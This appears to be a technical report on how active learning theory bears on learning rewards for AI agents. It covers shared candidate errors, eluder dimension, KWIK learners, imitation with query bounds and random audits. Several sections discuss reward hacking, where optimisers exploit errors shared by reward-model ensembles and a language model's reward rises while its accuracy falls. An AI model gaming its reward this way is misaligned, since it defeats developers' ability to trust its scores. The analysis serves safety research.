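The label bounds based on the disagreement coefficient θ assume that cases come from a fixed distribution, and the strongest ones also assume that some hypothesis in the class is correct. They guarantee a small average error, which the learner can confirm only by relying on the same assumptions. These assumptions may be close enough to true for sorting web pages, but they are harder to defend for learning a reward, because an agent acts on what it has learned and its actions change the cases it encounters.

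### A mistake that every candidate shares

Suppose the eight candidate rewards for a cleaning robot differ on hidden dirt, noise and moved papers, but none accounts for the cat. They all rank a spotless room with the cat shut in a cupboard above a slightly dusty room with the cat asleep on the sofa. This pair lies outside the region of disagreement, so the robot never asks about it. Three questions narrow the list to one candidate, which still ranks these two rooms in the wrong order.

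Agnostic methods such as A² allow for the case where no candidate reward is correct, but they do not fix the candidates' errors. If every candidate misjudges the same 5% of comparisons, the best error ν is at least 0.05. A learner with ε = 0.001 may then return a reward with an error of 0.051 and still meet its guarantee of at most ν + ε.

Reward models for language models share some mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reported that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards once developers use them to train a language model. A learner could ask about those differences. But all the models in an ensemble also shared some errors, which the language model could exploit to earn high scores. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but they did not eliminate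 the problem.

The simplest remedy is a random audit, in which the learner also requests labels for random cases on which all the candidates agree. If a shared mistake affects a tenth of these cases, 29 audits find an example with 95% probability. If it affects one in a thousand, that takes about 3,000. Audits therefore catch common mistakes with few labels, but for rare ones the number of audits needed grows with 1/ε, as in passive learning. An audit only reveals the mistake, so if the label contradicts every candidate, someone has to come up with new candidates.

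A wider set of candidates can turn a shared mistake into a disagreement that the learner will ask about. The number of extra labels this requires depends on how the set grows. Suppose the developers add 60 features, including one for the cat's comfort, to a linear reward that had 20. If the differences between outcomes point in all directions equally often, d quadruples and θ roughly doubles, so CAL's label bound grows about eightfold, ignoring logarithms. The wider set may be worth the extra labels. But if the developers add a separate candidate for every conceivable exception, they create a large star set, and the learner may have to check the exceptions one by one. If the class contained every possible rule, CAL could never infer a label for a new case, because both answers would always fit the earlier labels.

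A broader class of candidate rewards is more likely to contain the correct one, but it may save fewer labels. The savings depend on the class having enough structure that an answer about one case settles others.

### Concepts with several possible extensions

The list may also lack a correct reward because none exists. Armstrong doubts that every concept has one right extension to new situations, and gives liberty as an example. He distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are undefined in the new situation. More questions help with the first kind. People can also answer questions about the second kind, but their answers don't reveal a preference they already had.

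Suppose a robot looks after a forgetful man who sometimes wanders off at night, and it asks people whether it should lock the front door. If 60% say yes and 40% say no, the candidate that follows the majority contradicts 40% of the answers. If such questions make up a tenth of all cases, they alone add 0.04 to ν, even though nobody answered by mistake. Here ν measures how much people disagree with one another, and the theory's "best hypothesis" is the one that sides with the majority in a moral dispute. If people are evenly split, both candidates have the same error, and no number of labels can show that one is better.

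Armstrong's alternative is to act on several extensions at once. If two candidates R₁ and R₂ always give positive values, the agent can maximise

log R₁ + log R₂.

Suppose the agent has 100 units of effort, and each unit adds one point to either R₁ or R₂. The sum is highest when each gets 50 units, and it is minus infinity if either gets none. This needs no further answers, but both extensions have to be among the candidates, and the agent has to be able to serve both. It can't if one requires a door to be locked and the other requires it to be unlocked.

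### Cases that depend on the agent

The bounds that use θ require cases to arrive independently from one distribution. An agent's ordinary work can violate this assumption by changing which cases arise. For example, once a robot has learned to put things away in cupboards, it will face many choices about cupboards that rarely came up before. CAL's limit of k − 1 queries for k candidates still holds, because it applies to every order of cases. For larger classes, the relevant quantity is the number of queries CAL makes under the worst order.

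The eluder dimension gives the answer. For a correct hypothesis h, it is the largest n for which there are cases x_1, …, x_n and hypotheses h_1, …, h_n in the class such that, for every i,

h_i(x_i) ≠ h(x_i), and h_i(x_j) = h(x_j) for all j < i.

So the labels of the earlier cases never determine the next label. The eluder dimension of the class is the largest value over all h. It is at least the star number, because each witness in a star set must agree with h on all the other cases, while the eluder dimension requires agreement only on the earlier ones.

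Thresholds have a star number of 2 but an infinite eluder dimension. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.5 and the cases are 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, all positive and each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. After the answer at 0.75, a threshold of 0.7 still fits and labels 0.625 as negative, so CAL has to query its label. The same happens at every step, so CAL makes 10,000 queries on 10,000 such cases, compared with about 18 when the cases are random. An optimiser could produce a similar sequence by improving a plan in ever smaller steps, since it would keep comparing plans of nearly equal value.

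Hanneke proved that the queries can continue forever in every infinite class. For a finite class with two labels, the eluder dimension lies between log₂|H| and |H| − 1. The lower bound follows from repeatedly choosing a case on which the remaining hypotheses disagree and giving it the label that most of them predict. At least half of the hypotheses survive each step, so there are at least log₂|H| steps. In an infinite class, one of the two labels always leaves infinitely many hypotheses, so there is always another case to query.

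The best reply is that many of these queries don't matter. In the earlier example with dirt and noise, the learner finds a weight w between 0 and 1 by asking people to compare x units of dirt with one unit of noise. The two outcomes differ in reward by |x − w|, so choosing the wrong one when x is close to w loses almost no reward. If the learner accepts any loss of up to 0.01, it has to ask only when x is more than 0.01 from both ends of the range that could still contain w. Each answer removes more than 0.01 from that range, so fewer than 100 questions are enough, whatever order the comparisons come in.

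Hanneke also discusses an eluder dimension for functions with numerical values, which ignores differences smaller than a chosen ε. It is infinite if no finite list of functions comes within ε of every function in the class on every case, and finite if some finite list comes close enough. Linear rewards with bounded weights and features have such a list. Many common classes do not, so this reply works only for some rewards.

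### Learners that admit what they don't know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed KWIK, a model of learning for agents whose actions affect their data. An adversary chooses the correct function from the class and the order of the cases. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. The learner fails if any answer is not within ε of the truth, and it must keep the probability of failure below δ. The number of times it says "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed limit.

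For a finite class without noise, the basic KWIK algorithm follows the same rule as CAL and has the same limit of |H| − 1 questions. Numerical answers can greatly reduce the number of questions. In an example from Li and colleagues, the cost of each step on a route is a weighted sum of three features. If a step with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, a step with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The learner needs to ask only about feature vectors that aren't linear combinations of earlier ones, so a linear reward with 20 features takes at most 20 exact ratings, regardless of the order in which the vectors arrive.

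Noise removes most of this advantage. The bound for noisy ratings is of order d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features (d = 20) and ε = 0.1, that is 80 million ratings, far more than people could supply.

Numerical answers can also show that the correct hypothesis is missing from the class. CAL requests a yes-or-no label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them always fits the answer. But if the remaining hypotheses predict ratings of 3 and 5 and the person answers 1, the learner knows that none of them is right. It still won't detect a wrong prediction that they all share, because it doesn't ask about cases where they agree.

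Comparisons remain difficult when they arrive in the worst order. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, shows that the limit of |H| − 1 questions cannot be improved for a row of thresholds, so a KWIK learner with a million thresholds may have to ask 999,999 questions. The paper also shows that allowing one mistake reduces this to about √(2|H|), or 1,414.

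A simpler version of their method shows why. For each case, the learner counts the remaining hypotheses on each side. If the smaller side has at least 1,000, the learner asks. Each answer then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 1,000 of these questions. Otherwise, it accepts the larger side's answer without asking. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish with fewer than 1,000 further questions. With three permitted mistakes, the limit for a million hypotheses falls to about 126 questions.

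The learner in this model always finds out when it has made a mistake. An agent might not, especially if nobody sees the result, and some mistakes can't be undone. Accepting some mistakes in order to ask fewer questions is attractive for a robot that might put a cup in the wrong cupboard, but much less so for one that might throw away a passport.

### Imitation with a query bound

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows both an environment that never resets and answers that are partly random. Its learner imitates a person instead of learning a reward. It starts with a finite or countable list of models of how the person chooses actions, assigns each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever the person acts.

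At each step, the learner finds the lowest probability that any still-plausible model gives to each action. It takes each action with that probability, and asks the person to decide with the probability left over. Suppose two models are plausible. One gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner picks A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1.

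Let q_t be the probability of a query at step t, |A| the number of possible actions and w the prior probability of the true model. A parameter α sets how improbable a model has to be before the learner ignores it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of all the q_t³ is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

The query probability q_t therefore tends to zero without any assumption about the distribution of situations. The total number of queries can still be infinite. If q_t were 1/√t, the cubes of q_t would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

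An event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge also provably remains unlikely with the imitator. The proof requires that the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and that the learner never drop the true model. The second condition holds with probability at least 1 − α/w, so a smaller α is safer, but it makes the query bound much larger.

The toy example has about half a million models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for demanding clients. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries on average, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which, like CAL's constants, is far more pessimistic than the observed behaviour.

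The assumption about the distribution is no longer needed, but the list of candidates must still include the true model. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a main weakness and consider it unrealistic in many settings. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, and they can offer no general guidance on how to make one. They describe a difficult case, similar to a star set, in which one model differs from the true model at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. Each answer then makes the true model only slightly more probable.

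### Several known environments

A robot that may work in any of k known environments is a case between a single fixed distribution and an adversary. The goal is a low error in the worst environment. A rule that achieves this also has a low error in every mixture of the environments, so the guarantee still holds if the robot only changes how much time it spends in each.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* gives an algorithm that, if ν is at most ε/100, needs on the order of

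θ_max · (d + k) · ln(1/ε)

labels, where θ_max is the largest disagreement coefficient among the k distributions. Earlier bounds had dk in place of d + k. For a linear reward with 20 features, ten environments, θ_max = 14 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the figure from about 12,900 to 1,900, ignoring constants.

If ν is large compared with ε, the bound gains a term of order kν/ε², because the learner also has to request labels for cases on which all the hypotheses agree. The paper proves that a learner that returns a hypothesis from the class cannot avoid this term. With k = 10 environments, ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, kν/ε² is 5,000 labels.

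For example, suppose reward A makes no mistakes in homes and reward B misjudges 10% of cases there. In offices, they disagree on 5% of cases, where B is always right, and both are wrong on another fraction u. If u is zero, A's worst error across the two places is 5% and B's is 10%, so A is better. If u is 10%, A's worst error is 15% and B's is still 10%, so B is better. The choice depends on u, but labels from the region of disagreement give no information about u. Here, auditing cases where the candidates agree helps to choose between them as well as to check them.

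The method needs unlabelled cases from every environment in advance. It gives no guarantee for an environment missing from those cases, including one that the agent's own actions create.

### Rare mistakes under optimisation

A reward that is wrong about one case in a thousand may seem good enough, but an optimiser searches for high-scoring outcomes, and some of the highest scores may be mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a language model against one reward model did not improve the language model's score on another reward model trained on the same data.

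Averaging the scores of several evaluators reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) is about how a limited search can exploit the error that remains. For example, suppose 1,000 responses are all equally good, and each evaluator's score contains an error shared by all evaluators and an error of its own, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The response that one evaluator scores highest is overrated by about 4.6 points on average. Using the average score of 100 evaluators reduces this to about 3.3 points, and adding more evaluators cannot reduce it below about 3.2.

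Something similar happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a language model on mathematics problems using rewards from a group of evaluating models. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

One response, suggested by active learning theory, is to demand a much smaller average error. The calculation below is new to this report. Suppose the agent's final policy makes every case at most C times as likely as it was in the distribution used for learning. If the learned reward is wrong on a share e of the original cases, it is wrong on at most a share C·e of the cases the policy produces. To guarantee that this share is at most ε, the learner needs an error of at most ε/C.

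| C | Error needed for ε = 0.01 | Passive learning, C/ε | Active learning, ln(C/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 100,000,000 | 18.4 |

For C = 1,000,000, the factor 1/ε in the passive label count becomes 100,000,000, but its natural logarithm is only about 18. Optimisation this strong multiplies the passive count by a million and the active count by four. A binary search for a threshold would take 27 questions instead of seven.

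C can reach such values in practice. If a system generates n responses and returns the one with the highest reward, a given response can be returned only if it is among the n, so it becomes at most n times as likely. A pair of responses both chosen this way is at most n² times as likely, which is a million for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. If training leads to outcomes that the original distribution never produced, C is infinite and the calculation gives no useful result.

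It also needs conditions that are hard to meet:

- θ has to stay bounded down to an error of ε/C. If the candidates form a star set, with a separate candidate for each possible loophole, θ(ε/C) can be 100 million and the savings vanish.
- The learner needs enough unlabelled cases to encounter the rare ones, which means at least 100 million, and about two billion for d = 20. People don't have to look at them, but a program has to generate them and check each one for disagreement.
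- The best candidate has to be almost perfect. If ν = 0.001, the agnostic term dν²/(ε/C)² is ten billion times d. The best candidate's own mistakes can also become a million times as likely, and could then fill the policy's entire behaviour. Random slips by the person are less harmful, provided that the correct reward is in the class and the noise is bounded.

The condition on θ is probably the most doubtful. If a reward's only error is one slightly wrong weight, a few answers can correct it everywhere. But when a reward has thousands of unrelated errors, each needs its own question, and an optimiser has to find only one that no question covered.

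The learner can reduce C by working in rounds. If each round of optimisation makes cases at most ten times as likely as in the round before, six rounds reach a factor of a million. The learner draws new cases from the current policy in each round, so keeping the error on them below 0.001 is enough to keep it below 0.01 in the next round. Passive learning's factor is then 1,000 per round, or 6,000 in total, instead of 100 million. For active learning, the total of the logarithms rises from 18 to 41, but the learner needs far fewer unlabelled cases and has to check only the loopholes that the current policy makes common. However, correcting the reward may lead the policy to different kinds of cases, so six rounds might not be enough. The policy must also be able to run in each round without doing serious harm.

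### Agreement among candidates is not evidence

CAL can stop once the remaining hypotheses agree about nearly every case, but only if one of them is assumed to be correct. Without that assumption, their agreement puts no limit on the error. For example, two copies of the same reward agree about everything before anyone has answered a question, whether or not that reward is correct.

Agreement among reward models was a poor guide to accuracy in an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), described in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They trained ensembles of reward models for language and requested labels where the models' predictions were uncertain. This did no better than choosing cases at random, and the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Gleave and Irving attribute this partly to the similarity of the models, which were all fine-tuned from the same language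 model.

Evidence that the candidates are right must include labels for cases on which they agree. If a reward makes no mistakes in 300 random audits of such cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on them is below 1%. Confirming an error rate of one in 100 million this way would take about 300 million audits. A learner might reach that rate with a few hundred well-chosen questions, but the only grounds for believing it had would be the assumption that the correct reward was among the candidates.

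Auditing the cases that the optimised policy produces takes far fewer audits. The target error is then 0.01 instead of 0.01/C, so 300 audits are again enough, however strong the optimisation was. These audits also need no assumption about the candidates. But the result holds only while the policy and the situations it faces stay the same as in the audit. The audits also have to come before any harmful action, for instance in a simulation close enough to the real setting.

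People can also choose what to check. In the search queries of Beygelzimer and colleagues, a person looks for a case that every remaining candidate gets wrong. Someone who knows that the household has a cat may think of the cupboard immediately, while random audits could miss it for months. Finding such a case proves that the list of candidates is incomplete, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the list is complete.

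The imitator described by Cohen and colleagues never has to decide when to stop asking. It has some chance of querying as long as its plausible models differ, which suits an agent that keeps meeting new situations and has someone available to answer. But it too acts without asking when those models agree. If they all make the same wrong prediction with certainty, the probability of a query is zero.

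An audit compares the reward only with the answers people give, so it can't detect an error common to both. For example, people who judge a room from a photograph will approve of one with dirt under the rug, and a reward that penalises only visible dirt will also give that room a good score. The audit would detect this error only if someone looked under the rug before answering.
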